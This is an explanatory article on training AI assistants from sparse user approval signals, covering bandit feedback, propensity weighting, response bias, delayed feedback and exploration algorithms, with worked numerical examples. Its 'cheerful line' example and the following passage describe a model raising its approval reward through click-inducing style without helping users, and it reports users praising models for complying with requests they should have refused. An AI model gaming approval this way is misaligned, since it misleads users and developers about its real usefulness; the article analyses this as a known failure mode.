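# Learning from binary user approval in deployed AI assistants

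## How a click of approval becomes a training reward

Learning from binary user approval means training an AI assistant, such as a chatbot or a tool that proposes code edits, on the yes-or-no signals its users give while working with it. These approval signals may be button clicks, such as a thumbs up or a heart under a reply, or other actions, such as keeping a proposed edit. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models, Lambert notes that some applications use feedback from everyday users only to compare models. Others, including Meta's chatbot and the code editor Cursor, use it for training.

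Learning from user clicks is older than chatbots. *Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (Swaminathan and Joachims, 2015) describes it as ubiquitous in ad placement, web search and recommendation. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents Meta's training on hearts as a continuation of the recommenders that YouTube and Facebook built on clicks, views and likes. Those earlier systems are relevant because they also optimise a sparse binary signal that people give for their own reasons. A reader clicks a headline to read the story, and a user may tap a heart simply to end a conversation on a friendly note.

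### From prompt to model update

As an illustration with made-up numbers, suppose a user asks an assistant to draft an email declining a wedding invitation. A language model writes the reply in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it gives every possible next token a probability, and the system draws one. The probability of the whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The model is therefore a policy, a rule that gives each possible reply $y$ to a prompt $x$ a probability, written $\pi(y \mid x)$. Suppose only three replies are possible: a brief one with probability 0.6, a warm one with 0.3 and a long one with 0.1. The system draws the warm one, and the user taps the thumbs up.

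The system logs the tap. In Swaminathan and Joachims's scheme, a useful log entry has four parts: the input, the output, the feedback, and the probability with which the system chose that output. Here the entry would hold the prompt, the warm reply, a 1 for the approval, and a probability of 0.3. The probability is easy to neglect. *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (2016) presents a general service for systems of this kind, built around a loop of four steps (explore, log, learn, deploy). It argues that existing systems concentrate on learning and deploying but ignore or mishandle exploring and logging, the steps that produce the data.

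Next the verdict has to become a reward, the number that training tries to raise. The developer chooses this number. The plainest choice is 1 for a thumbs up and 0 for everything else, but "everything else" includes silence. Han and colleagues gave a 0 to every reply without a heart, so the zeros mix replies that annoyed someone with replies that pleased someone who never taps hearts. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describes a scheme with a negative number for a rejected suggestion, which is possible where the user has to accept or reject. Developers often also train a reward model, a second model that predicts the verdict and can then score replies that no user has rated. Whatever the source of the number $r(x,y)$, training tries to raise its average over the prompts that users send and the replies that the policy writes:

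$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\,r(x,y)\,]$$

The update makes rewarded replies more likely. After one small step, the warm reply might have a probability of 0.35, the brief one 0.55 and the long one still about 0.10. The developer then deploys the updated model, and the next users tap to rate its replies.

### The answers that nobody saw

In this example the brief reply lost five percentage points, even though nobody had judged it. The probabilities have to add up to one, so raising the probability of the reply on the screen lowers the probability of at least one other. The log entry would be the same whether the user would have rejected the brief reply, approved all three replies, or liked the brief one best.

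Data of this sort is bandit feedback, which means it rates only the answer that was shown. The textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) puts bandit feedback at one end of a scale and full feedback at the other, with partial feedback in between. Investment gives full feedback, since an investor who bought one stock can look up how all the others did. A shop gets partial feedback when a customer refuses a price, because it learns that the customer would also have refused any higher price but learns nothing certain about lower ones. Ordinary supervised learning amounts to full feedback, because every training example comes with the correct answer, which the developer can use to score every other answer.

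A heart is also a weaker signal than a 1 from an automatic checker. *Rethinking Reinforcement fine-tuning of LLMs* (2026) points out that when a program verifies the answer to a mathematics problem, the reward shows that the answer is correct, and the model need not look for a better one. A heart shows only that one user liked one reply enough to tap, and there may be a better reply that the model has never written.

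Repeated updates correct some of this. Suppose users would approve all three emails equally often. The update pushes the brief one up each time the system shows it and down each time the system shows one of the others. In the simplest version of the update, with a reward of 1 for each reply, the average push on a reply (strictly, on the score from which the model computes its probability) equals its share of the log minus the probability that the current policy gives it. When the logged replies came from the current policy, the two numbers are equal and the pushes cancel, as they should.

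Suppose an older model wrote the log. It produced the brief reply 60% of the time, while the current model does so 20% of the time. The average push on the brief reply is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 upwards, although users like it no better than the rest. Training on this log is off-policy learning, which uses data from an earlier or different model, whereas on-policy learning uses data that the current model produced. Jain points out that every update makes the existing data off-policy, since the samples now come from the previous policy. Usage varies, and Lambert observes that in work on human preferences, "on-policy" often means only that the answers came from the current family of models.

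### One choice or a whole conversation

The simplest formal model of learning from clicks comes from news recommendation. In *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, Li, Chu and colleagues (2010) studied a module on Yahoo's front page. On each visit, their algorithm used descriptions of the reader and the available articles to pick one article, then received a payoff of 1 for a click or 0 for none. This kind of learner is called a contextual bandit. It observes a situation, picks one action and gets one reward, on the assumption that its choice does not affect the next situation. The name comes from the slot machine, or one-armed bandit, and a gambler who must decide which machine in a row to play. On a dataset of more than 33 million events, Li and colleagues report 12.5% more clicks than with a standard bandit that ignored who was reading, and a larger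 advantage where data was scarce.

Reinforcement learning in its full form drops the assumption that choices leave the next situation alone. Lambert illustrates it with a thermostat: switching on the heater changes the temperature, and the changed temperature is what the thermostat must act on next. The learner therefore maximises a sum of rewards over a whole sequence of states $s_t$ and actions $a_t$,

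$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

where $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. It also has to work out which of many earlier actions deserves the credit for a reward that arrives late.

A language model's reply can be treated as a series of actions, where each token is an action and the text so far is the state, or as a single action. *Back to Basics* (2024) argues that modeling each token separately adds little when training from human feedback. The text so far and the new token fully determine the next state, and the quality score arrives only with the last token, so the problem reduces to one prompt, one complete reply and one reward. Machine translation researchers had reached the same formulation before current language models existed. *One Framework to Rule Them All* (2025) recounts that they treated a full translated sentence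 as one action and tried to improve a running system with noisy and sparse feedback from its users.

Unlike the news site, an assistant doesn't have a short list of options to choose from. With an illustrative vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ possible replies of 100 tokens, so no system can try each of them even once. It has to generalise from the replies it has shown to similar ones, whether or not users care about the ways in which they are similar.

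A contextual bandit models a chat well when the user's verdict concerns the reply just shown and that reply does little to change what the user needs next. Translating a paragraph or completing a line of code comes close. Longer conversations can also fit if the developer includes the earlier turns in the context and trains only for the best next reply. Lambert describes how one conversation can be unrolled into many training prompts in this way. This setup cannot account for a reply's effect on later turns. For example, a clarifying question may get no approval even if it leads to a much better answer two turns later. The setup may also reward a cheerful goodbye that earns a heart but cuts off the questions the user still had.

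For cases like these, the view over several turns is the right one, but it leaves the learner with a single bit of feedback on many actions. In return, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), the learner can reward intermediate steps that recur in sequences people preferred, which the bandit formulation cannot do directly. Working out which actions deserve credit gets harder as assistants take on longer jobs. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, expect users of Cursor's coding agent to check in less often and to judge a complete outcome when they do. A developer can still treat the entire job as one action. The user's verdict will probably be better informed, but it will provide less information about which step earned it.

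### One bit from a user, one bit from an annotator

Standard reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) also relies on binary judgements, but it collects them from paid annotators. In OpenAI's InstructGPT, the early template for the method, annotators followed written guidelines and said which of the answers to the same prompt was better. According to Lambert, OpenAI first trained a model on roughly 10,000 examples of instructions and answers, then trained a reward model on comparisons of answers to 33,000 prompts, and finally trained the language model against that reward model on 31,000 prompts. Some projects let annotators mark how much better an answer is on a five- or eight-point scale, but developers commonly reduce these ratings to a binary preference when they train the reward model.

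So both methods may end with one bit, but the bits answer different questions. Let $q(x,y)$ stand for the quality of a reply and $b$ for everything else that moves a person towards approval, such as a generous temperament, a good mood or an easy question. A simple model of the thumbs up, with $\sigma$ as a function that squeezes any number into a probability, is

$$P(\text{approve } y) = \sigma\big(q(x,y) + b\big)$$

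When the same person compares two replies to the same prompt, $b$ applies to both and drops out:

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \sigma\big(q(x,y_1) - q(x,y_2)\big)$$

The log records a thumbs up the same way whether the user approves of nearly everything or almost nothing. Paired comparisons mostly remove the effect of this difference between users, but they are only relative. As Lambert stresses, the winning answer may be wrong, so long as the other was worse.

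Theorists call learning from such comparisons the dueling bandits problem. Its formal setup closely resembles that of RLHF, but *The Alignment Ceiling* (2023) cautions that research on it is mainly theoretical and uses much smaller models, datasets and tasks.

Annotation has other advantages over user approval. The developer chooses which prompts and answers to have judged, and an annotator judges each of them, whereas only about one in a thousand replies from Meta's chatbot received a heart. User approval always comes from the person who wrote the prompt, but a developer using annotators can ask someone else to judge the answers, which Lambert discusses as a possible guard against flattery.

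However, user approval has advantages in cost and relevance. Collecting comparisons can cost hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars, while a running product accumulates logs at little extra expense. Annotators also judge responses they did not need themselves, such as the email. Han and colleagues argue that, at a large scale, annotators who follow a company's guidelines may not share users' goals and tastes. The argument is reasonable, but it supports listening to users in general and does not establish that the few who tap a heart are typical.

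### Counting the people who did not answer

Survey statisticians have long used simple arithmetic to correct for uneven response rates. Suppose a town has 1,000 residents, half of them retired and half working. Each retired resident has a 50% chance of answering a questionnaire, and each working resident has a 25% chance. If 80% of retired residents and 40% of working residents approve of a new bus route, the true approval rate is 60%.

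The survey receives 250 answers from retired residents, 200 of them favourable, and 125 from working residents, 50 of them favourable. The raw rate is 250 favourable answers out of 375, or 67%, which is too high because retired residents are over-represented. Counting each retired resident's answer twice and each working resident's answer four times gives 400 + 200 = 600 favourable answers out of a weighted total of 1,000, so the estimate is 60% again.

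This is inverse propensity weighting. A propensity is the probability that something was shown, seen or answered, and the method counts each observed case as one divided by its chance of being observed. For $n$ people with verdicts $v_i$ and propensities $p_i$ the estimate is

$$\hat{v} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i\ \text{observed}} \frac{v_i}{p_i}$$

This weighting works because person $i$ contributes $v_i/p_i$ with probability $p_i$ and nothing otherwise, which averages out to $v_i$. The propensities must be correct and above zero, since no weight can recover a group that never answers. Those who answer must also resemble the silent members of their own group. If annoyed workers are more likely to reply than contented ones, counting each worker four times amplifies that bias.

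Learning from approval uses the same division with three different probabilities. The first is the probability that a user responds at all, which the developer must estimate. The second is the probability that the system showed a particular answer, which a language model can compute as it writes. In the log entry for the warm email, this probability is 0.3. The third is the probability that the user saw the item, which matters most for lists, where a user may not notice the tenth result however good it is.

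When all three probabilities apply, they are multiplied, each conditional on the steps before it. For example, if the system shows an answer with probability 0.5, the user sees a shown answer with probability 0.8, and a user who sees it leaves a verdict with probability 0.01, then the verdict reaches the log with probability 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.004. Its weight is 1/0.004 = 250, whether the user clicked by accident or after careful thought.

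## Choosing the signal and accounting for who responds

A developer has to decide what counts as a response before correcting for who responds. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) gives three examples from business use: whether the customer accepted the proposed solution, whether a worker had to edit the draft before sending it, and whether the finished document passed a compliance check. Chatbots and code editors have other possible signals, which differ in how often they occur and how much the user knows at the time.

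| Signal | How often it arrives | Delay | What it is evidence of | Can the user see whether the task was done? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | Rarely | Seconds | Approval or disapproval, with no reason | Only if the answer is easy to check |
| Heart | Very rarely | Seconds | Liking, thanks or friendliness | Only if the answer is easy to check |
| Accepted edit | For nearly every suggestion | Seconds | The edit looked right | Partly, since the code has not run yet |
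| Kept edit | For every accepted suggestion | Minutes to days | The edit survived some use | Usually |
| Dissatisfied follow-up | Often, in long conversations | One turn | A problem that the user noticed | Only if the error shows |
| Return the next day | For every user | A day | The product is worth using | Often, but the visit does not reveal it |

The last column shows a difference between assistants and most recommenders. A listener knows whether she likes a song, but someone who asks whether two medicines are safe together can judge only whether the reply is clear and sounds confident. A thumbs up on that reply mostly measures how convincing it was. Programmers can judge better because they can run the code. Keeping an edit is therefore a better-informed sign of approval than accepting it, although people also keep bad code because they never look at it again.

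A return visit has a different weakness, which is that it doesn't show which replies helped. If a user received twenty replies on Monday and came back on Tuesday, all twenty get the same label of 1. She may also have come back because Monday's replies failed and she still needed an answer.

Follow-up messages are more plentiful than clicks and more often negative. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled every user message after the opening request in 109 conversations, including 34 from WildChat, a collection of logs from a free chatbot whose users agreed to share them. In the WildChat conversations, 30 of the 34 second messages contained feedback on the previous reply, as did 85 of the 86 messages from the fifth onwards. The paper defines negative feedback broadly, to include rephrasing a request or asking for clarification. Praise was rare. A developer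 who trains on hearts therefore sees almost only approval, while one who reads follow-ups sees mostly negative feedback, possibly about the same assistant.

### What silence can mean

Meta chose to train on heart reactions, which are so rare that how replies without one are treated affects nearly all of the training data. A user who clicks nothing may have copied the answer and gone back to work, or given up in disgust. She may not have read the reply, may never click buttons, or may not yet know whether the advice was good.

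Scoring silence as 0, as Meta's team did, treats all these people as if they had withheld approval. The developer could instead drop the silent cases and train only on explicit verdicts, which assumes that the people who clicked are typical. A third option is to treat the missing verdicts as unknown and try to estimate them, which also requires assumptions about the people who didn't click.

Dropping cases where users leave no verdict is safe if the data are missing at random. *Collaborative Prediction and Ranking with Non-Random Missing Data* (Marlin and Zemel, 2009) explains that, for recommenders, this means the probability that a rating is missing does not depend on its value or on the value of any other missing rating. The condition fails when unhappy users are more likely to click than happy ones. The result is response bias, distortion that arises because users who leave a verdict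 differ from those who do not.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, an assistant gives 100,000 answers, and 70% of them satisfy the user. Satisfied users click thumbs up 1% of the time, while dissatisfied users click thumbs down 4% of the time because annoyance is a stronger motive. This produces 700 thumbs up from the 70,000 satisfied users and 1,200 thumbs down from the 30,000 dissatisfied ones. Observed approval is therefore 700 out of 1,900, or 37%, even though 70% of the answers satisfied the user.

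If the developer knows the two response rates, inverse propensity weighting corrects the estimate. Each up counts as 1/0.01 = 100 satisfied users and each down as 1/0.04 = 25 dissatisfied users. The weighted totals are 70,000 satisfied and 30,000 dissatisfied users, which returns the estimate to 70%.

Now suppose the assistant starts ending its answers with a cheerful line, such as "Have a great day!" The line doesn't help users with their tasks, but it puts satisfied users in a friendlier mood and doubles their click rate to 2%. The log now contains 1,400 ups and the same 1,200 downs.

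| | Without the cheerful line | With the cheerful line |
|---|---|---|
| True satisfaction | 70% | 70% |
| Approval among those who clicked | 37% | 54% |
| Average reward if an up is 1 and everything else 0 | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| Estimate corrected with the old response rates | 70% | 82% |

The assistant with the cheerful line scores higher on every measure the developer can see. Its advantage is largest when a missing response counts as 0. Under that rule, an assistant that satisfied every user but left out the line would earn an average reward of 1.0%, less than the 1.4% earned by one that satisfies 70% of users and includes it. Adding the line would therefore raise a model's reward more than fixing the other 30% of its answers.

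The corrected estimate fails because it still uses the old weight even though the response rate has changed. The developer's one warning sign is that the weighted counts add up to 140,000 + 30,000 = 170,000, when they should add up to about 100,000, the number of answers the assistant gave.

### Estimating who responds

The click log alone cannot supply the response rates. Let $s$ be the share of satisfied users, and $r_+$ and $r_-$ the click rates of satisfied and dissatisfied users. The log of the original assistant fixes only two products:

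$$s\,r_+ = 0.007 \qquad (1-s)\,r_- = 0.012$$

The log gives two equations for three unknowns, which are the satisfaction rate and the click rates of satisfied and dissatisfied users. Satisfaction of 70% fits the log if satisfied users click 1% of the time and dissatisfied users 4%. Satisfaction of 37% also fits if everybody clicks 1.9% of the time. Any satisfaction rate between 0.7% and 98.8% fits with some pair of click rates.

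A random survey provides the missing fact. The developer picks, say, 1,000 answers by lot, whether or not anyone clicked on them, and asks each user if the answer did what they needed. If 700 say yes, about 70,000 of the 100,000 answers satisfied, and the 700 ups imply a click rate of 1%. Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*, write the same step with Bayes' rule, for a rating of value $v$:

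$$P(\text{rated} \mid v) = \frac{P(v \mid \text{rated})\,P(\text{rated})}{P(v)}$$

Both terms in the numerator come from the click log, and the denominator comes from the survey. With 1,000 responses, chance alone could move the 70% by up to about three percentage points either way.

Since the survey already measures overall satisfaction, the response rates are useful mainly for interpreting clicks on answers it did not cover, such as those about tax or those from a newer model. This works only while the rates stay the same, and they may differ between groups of users and between styles of answer. In the example, a second survey on answers with the cheerful line would find satisfaction still at 70% and a click rate of 2%, showing that satisfaction had not improved. If most of the randomly chosen users ignore the question, the survey has a response bias of its own.

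### What carries over from songs and coats

Yahoo ran such a survey on its internet radio service in 2006. *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (Marlin, Zemel and colleagues, 2012) describes the study, in which each listener rated ten songs drawn at random from a set of 1,000. The researchers compared these ratings with the same listeners' ratings from ordinary use. Ratings of four or five stars were many times rarer among the random songs. In about 1,700 cases, a listener had rated the same song both ways, and the two ratings agreed well, so the gap came mainly from which songs people had rated in ordinary use. The listeners were volunteers, not a random sample of users.

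The listeners also reported how often they rate songs. For songs they love, 94% chose "very often", compared with 78% for songs they hate and 37% for songs that leave them neutral. If users of assistants behave the same way, developers get the least feedback on merely adequate answers, which are probably most of what an assistant produces.

Marlin and Zemel used the data to test whether modeling who rates improves predictions. They trained several recommenders on ratings people had volunteered. The two that modeled who rates best predicted ratings of the random songs, but an otherwise similar recommender without such a model did better on held-out volunteered ratings. A developer who tested only on volunteered ratings would therefore have picked the wrong system.

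Schnabel and colleagues showed that such a test can make the worse of two sets of predictions look better. They used a computer to fill in a complete table of film ratings, then revealed 5% of them, with high ratings more likely to be revealed. They scored two sets of predictions with deliberate errors. The first predicted five stars for some one-star films, and the second predicted five stars for the same number of four-star films. The true average errors were 0.102 stars for the first set and 0.026 for the second, but on the revealed ratings alone they were 0.011 and 0.173. Inverse propensity weighting recovered both true values.

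The weighting also helped with real data. On the Yahoo songs, the researchers estimated response rates from 5% of the random ratings, and the mean squared error on the rest fell from 1.89 to 0.99. They also ran an online coat shop with 290 paid participants, where they used the characteristics of shoppers and coats to predict who would rate what. The error on ratings of randomly picked coats, which they had kept for testing, fell from 1.20 to 1.09. In simulations, the weighted estimates were never worse than the unweighted ones, even when the rates were badly estimated.

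Part of this applies well to assistants. Song ratings are filtered twice, because listeners steer the radio towards music they like and then choose which songs to rate. An assistant's user normally sees the reply to her own request, so the main filter is her choice of whether to rate it, which a random survey can measure.

The reassurance about badly estimated rates applies less well to training a language model. In the cheerful-line example, the outdated correction is off by 12 points and the raw figure by 16, so the correction does give the better estimate. But training acts on the difference between styles of answer, and the corrected figures show a gain of 12 points when the true difference is zero. Training will therefore push the model towards the style that appears better. A song cannot change to attract more ratings, whereas training changes a language model's answers in whatever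 direction raises the reward, including towards whatever makes people click.

### Verdicts that arrive late

Advertisers also have trouble interpreting silence. *Stochastic Bandit Models for Delayed Conversions* (2017) describes how a click on an advertisement arrives within seconds, but the sale that the advertiser cares about takes hours or days, if it comes at all. Chapelle's *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising* (2014) puts the wait at up to a month after the ad appears. An advertiser therefore can't tell whether a click with no sale so far will still lead to one.

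Chapelle's solution, which *Display advertising* (2017) summarises as a mixture model, estimates both possibilities together. If $p$ is the probability of an eventual sale and $F(t)$ the share of eventual sales that happen within time $t$, then

$$P(\text{no sale by } t) = (1-p) + p\,\big(1-F(t)\big)$$

Suppose 10% of clicks lead to a sale and half of those sales happen within a day. After one day, 95% of clicks have no sale, but about one in nineteen of these will still lead to one. The model therefore treats a recent click without a sale as weaker evidence of failure than an old one.

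*Capturing Delayed Feedback in Conversion Rate Prediction via Elapsed-Time Sampling* lists two simpler methods. One is to wait a long time for the label. The other is to record a failure at once and add a success later if the sale comes through. Waiting gives more accurate labels but older data, which for a language model also means training further off-policy.

The delay model suits some approval signals and not others. It fits kept edits if deletion takes the place of the sale. An edit still there after an hour is either good or not yet deleted, and the same equation describes the mix. For next-day returns, the developer can wait a day. The model does little for thumbs and hearts. An advertiser can eventually treat "no sale" as a real negative because a buyer has to pay, but a satisfied user never has to click anything, so her silence stays ambiguous however long the developer waits.

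### The dispute over what users write

A user who types "no, I meant the 2019 figures" gives far more than one bit of information, but researchers disagree about how much a developer can learn from such messages. Liu and colleagues tested whether the content of a complaint improves training. They had GPT-4o-mini search for complaints in WildChat and in LMSYS, logs from a site where people compare anonymous chatbots. For each complaint, GPT-4o-mini wrote two new answers to the original request, one from scratch and one that took the complaint into account.

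A reward model that could see the complaint preferred the answer informed by it in 48% of LMSYS pairs and 44% of WildChat pairs. When the model saw only the original request, the figures were 19% and 9%.

The researchers then trained two small open models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on 20,000 rewritten answers per condition. With the WildChat data, Vicuna scored 6.86 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions, after training on answers informed by complaints, and 6.38 after training on answers written from scratch. On WildBench, which has longer and more complex requests, training on the complaint-informed answers gave the lower score, 23.4 against 28.0. Mistral also scored higher with complaint-informed answers on MT-Bench (6.32 against 5.77) and much lower on WildBench (31.8 against 51.7).

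They also tried using only whether each reaction was positive or negative, with KTO, a training method that accepts separate good and bad examples. With LMSYS reactions, Vicuna stayed at 6.09 on MT-Bench and fell from 26.0 to 21.3 on WildBench, but with WildChat reactions, Mistral rose from −19.0 to 11.7 on WildBench.

Requests that drew praise were slightly more toxic than average, and when the researchers inspected them, they found users praising the model for complying with requests it should have refused.

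Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, reply that the feedback is useful and that the usual evaluation hides its usefulness. They planted errors in answers themselves so that they would know for certain what was wrong. They took strong answers to 500 hard questions, mostly about code and mathematics, and had a model make four flawed copies of each: one with cause and effect swapped, one without a crucial detail, one with a wrong name or number, and one with a piece of logic reversed. The same model wrote three simulated user messages for each error: one saying only that the answer was wrong, one naming the problem, and one giving the fix.

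Two models, Gemini 3 Flash and the much smaller Qwen3-8B, then revised the damaged answers with or without a message. A stronger model with access to the correct fix checked whether the error was gone.

| Message to the revising model | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% fixed | 49.2% fixed |
| "Wrong" | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| The problem | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| The problem and the fix | 95.6% | 80.8% |

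The middle two rows are based on 400 damaged answers and the others on 2,000. The paper's text gives lower figures for Qwen than the table does, 42.7% without feedback and 77.9% with the fix. In the table, a bare "wrong" produces about a third of the gain from a full explanation. But for answers with cause and effect swapped, it lowered Gemini's success from 84.8% to 79.6%. The experiment also favors the bare verdict in one respect, because every damaged answer really was wrong, whereas a real thumbs down may express only a difference of taste.

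The researchers repeated the test on 1,000 complaints from real conversations. Gemini's revisions dealt with the complaint 89% of the time when it saw the message and 70% of the time when it did not. Qwen's did so 53% of the time with the message and 26% without it.

They then took the cases in which only the revision made with feedback had solved the problem and asked a model judge which revision was better. The judge chose the corrected answer 54.6% of the time for Gemini's revisions of planted errors and 34% of the time for its revisions after real complaints. The judge tended to reward polish, and the revisions made without feedback were more polished. When Gemini 3 Flash itself was the judge, it was less accurate on errors it could not fix unaided (72.2%) than on those it could (87.7%).

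The evidence from planted errors is strong because the right answer was known and human annotators agreed well with the automatic check (Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.81). On the real complaints, agreement was weak (0.24). The 34% figure deserves less confidence because it depends on the check correctly identifying which revision solved the problem.

This explains some of what Liu and colleagues found, particularly the low win rates from their reward model, but it explains the training results less easily. GPT-4 judged both benchmarks with the same instructions, and it scored the models trained on complaints higher on one and lower on the other. A general bias against such answers should have lowered both scores.

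A likelier cause is the kind of complaint that went into the training data. Don-Yehiya and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and later says that it should be vegan. A vegan recipe is the right revision for that user, but training a model to answer every pasta request with one makes it worse at following instructions. They filtered out such complaints, and a model classified only 47.9% of the complaints as relevant to everyone who asks the same question. Liu and colleagues did not filter them out, and they suggest that training on unspoken wishes may make a model follow the prompt less closely. Their complaint detector was also unreliable. In the fully labelled conversations, it found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback.

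The two findings are compatible. A complaint helps a model fix the answer it refers to, but it may still be poor training data for changing how the model answers other users. Don-Yehiya and colleagues expect their result to hold in training, but they did not train a model to test this.

### A verdict against a correction

Tablan and colleagues compared a one-bit verdict with a full correction for an agent that learns without changing its model. Their agent, running on Mistral Large, handled 97 simulated customer requests at a bank and could search about 700 policy documents. It attempted each request four times, and after each attempt it wrote a short rule into an external memory that it could search on later attempts. In one condition, it was told only whether it had succeeded. In another, it also received the verified sequence of correct actions after each failure.

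The agent succeeded in 6.4% of attempts without the memory, 10.3% with verdicts alone, and 17.0% with corrections. Of the 84 requests it never completed without the memory, it completed 5 with verdicts and 22 with corrections. Corrections helped more because, after a failure with only a verdict, the researchers let the agent record what to avoid but not what to do instead, which it had no way of knowing. However, the agent retained what it had already learned better with verdicts. After solving a request on one attempt, it solved it again on the next 88% of the time with verdicts, against 65% with corrections.

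The study's researchers work for the company that sells the memory system, and they ran each condition only once. Each request also appeared four times, which favours remembered rules. The most important limit for learning from approval is that the verdict came from a check of the bank's records and was always correct, while real customers sometimes thank an agent for work it failed to do.

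## Deciding how much to explore, and what it costs

If an assistant always gives the answer that looks best so far, it may never again show a better answer that users happened to reject a few times early on. Exploration means showing an answer other than the current best guess to learn about it. The user who gets that answer will on average be slightly worse off, but later users benefit from what is learned.

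Regret puts a number on this cost. It is the total reward lost by not always choosing the best action. If $p^*$ is the approval rate of the best option and $p_{a_t}$ is the approval rate of the option shown at step $t$, the expected regret after $T$ answers is

$$R(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left(p^* - p_{a_t}\right)$$

Suppose an assistant can answer in two styles, and users would approve style A 60% of the time and style B 55% of the time. Each use of B adds 0.05 to the regret, and each use of A adds nothing. The developer of a live system doesn't know these rates and can't calculate the regret, so researchers use it mainly to compare algorithms in proofs and simulations. Regret also accounts only for the styles the assistant has as options. If users would approve a third style 80% of the time but the assistant never writes it, always using A still counts as zero regret.

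### Three rules for choosing what to show

Li and colleagues describe the simplest rule, ε-greedy, which explores on a fixed share of traffic. With probability ε the system picks an option at random, and otherwise it picks the one with the highest observed approval. Every option keeps getting trials, so the estimates eventually become accurate. But the rule doesn't adjust its exploration to the evidence collected so far. The system explores as often after a million verdicts as after a hundred, and when it picks at random, it tries a clearly poor option as often as a close runner-up.

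The upper confidence bound rule, or UCB, adds a bonus for uncertainty to each option's observed approval $\hat{p}_a$ and picks the highest total. In the version that Li and colleagues tested, the bonus depends on the number of times $n_a$ that the system has shown the option:

$$\text{score}_a = \hat{p}_a + \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{n_a}}$$

Suppose 60 of 100 users approved style A and 11 of 20 approved style B. With $\alpha = 1$, A scores 0.60 + 0.10 = 0.70 and B scores 0.55 + 0.22 = 0.77, so the system shows B. With ten times as many verdicts in the same proportions, A scores 0.63 and B scores 0.62, so the system shows A. In other versions, the bonus also grows slowly with the total number of answers, so the system occasionally retries a neglected option.

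Thompson sampling uses chance where UCB uses a bonus. It shows each option with the probability that the option is the best one, given the verdicts so far. Chapelle and Li (2011), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Thompson Sampling*, give a short procedure for yes-or-no rewards. The system counts the approvals $S$ and the rejections $F$ of each option. Before any verdicts, it treats every approval rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely, which is the uniform prior. After the verdicts, Bayes' rule makes a rate $\theta$ likely in proportion to

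$$\theta^{S}(1-\theta)^{F}$$

This curve is the Beta distribution with parameters $S+1$ and $F+1$. For each new answer, the system draws one rate from each option's curve and shows the option with the higher draw.

A has 60 approvals in 100, so its curve is Beta(61, 41), with a mean of 0.598 and a standard deviation of 0.048. B has 11 in 20, so its curve is Beta(12, 10), with a mean of 0.545 and a standard deviation of 0.104. B's curve is so wide that its draw is higher than A's about one time in three. If the counts grow tenfold, to 600 in 1,000 and 110 in 200, the observed rates stay the same, but both curves become about a third as wide and B's draw is higher only about one time in eleven. Exploration therefore decreases as evidence accumulates, without a preset schedule.

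UCB and Thompson sampling also behave differently between updates. If style A has 60 approvals in 100 and style B has 11 in 20, UCB would give style B to every user until new verdicts came in, while Thompson sampling would give it to a third of them. The developer can log that one-in-three probability, called a propensity, and later use it to estimate how a different policy would have done.

### Adding what the system knows about the user

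A style that suits programmers may not suit students. Running a separate bandit for each kind of user would work, but each one would have to start from nothing. LinUCB, the algorithm that Li and colleagues introduced, describes the situation with a list of numbers $x$ and assumes that the expected reward of option $a$ is a weighted sum of them, $x^\top \theta_a$. It estimates the weights by regression on past verdicts and picks the option with the highest value of

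$$x^\top \hat{\theta}_a + \alpha \sqrt{x^\top A_a^{-1} x}, \qquad A_a = I + \sum x x^\top$$

where the sum runs over the earlier occasions on which the system chose $a$. The matrix $A_a$ records which kinds of situation the option has already met, and the square root is large for a situation unlike any of them.

In the simplest case, $x$ only marks which of two groups the user belongs to. The square root then simplifies to $1/\sqrt{1+n}$, where $n$ is the number of times the system has shown the option to that group. If it has shown style B to programmers 99 times and to students 3 times, the bonus is $0.1\alpha$ for a programmer and $0.5\alpha$ for a student, so the system will try B mainly on students because it has less data on them.

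With richer descriptions, the system can use one user's verdicts to help predict those of similar users. A second version of LinUCB also shares some weights between options, so a click on one political article raises the estimated chance of a click on another.

### What the exploration costs

Suppose the developer of the two-style assistant explores on 10% of a million answers, split evenly between the styles. Of those 100,000 answers, 50,000 use style B and lose an average of 0.05 approvals each, or 2,500 in total. Exploring at the same rate over the next million answers loses another 2,500, even though the developer by then knows which style is better.

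Cleverer rules can do much better when every answer gets a verdict. A result by the statisticians Lai and Robbins, which Chapelle and Li use as a yardstick, gives a lower bound on the regret of any algorithm that does well whatever the true rates happen to be. For two options it is

$$R(T) \gtrsim \ln T \cdot \frac{p^* - p}{D(p \,\|\, p^*)}, \qquad D(p\,\|\,p^*) = p \ln\frac{p}{p^*} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-p^*}$$

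The quantity $D$ measures how much a single verdict on the worse option helps to show that its rate is below $p^*$. For rates of 0.55 and 0.60, $D$ is only about 0.005, because the two rates are hard to tell apart. With $T$ at one million, $\ln T$ is 13.8 and the bound is about 134 lost approvals, or about 2,700 uses of style B. A second million would add only about 7 lost approvals.

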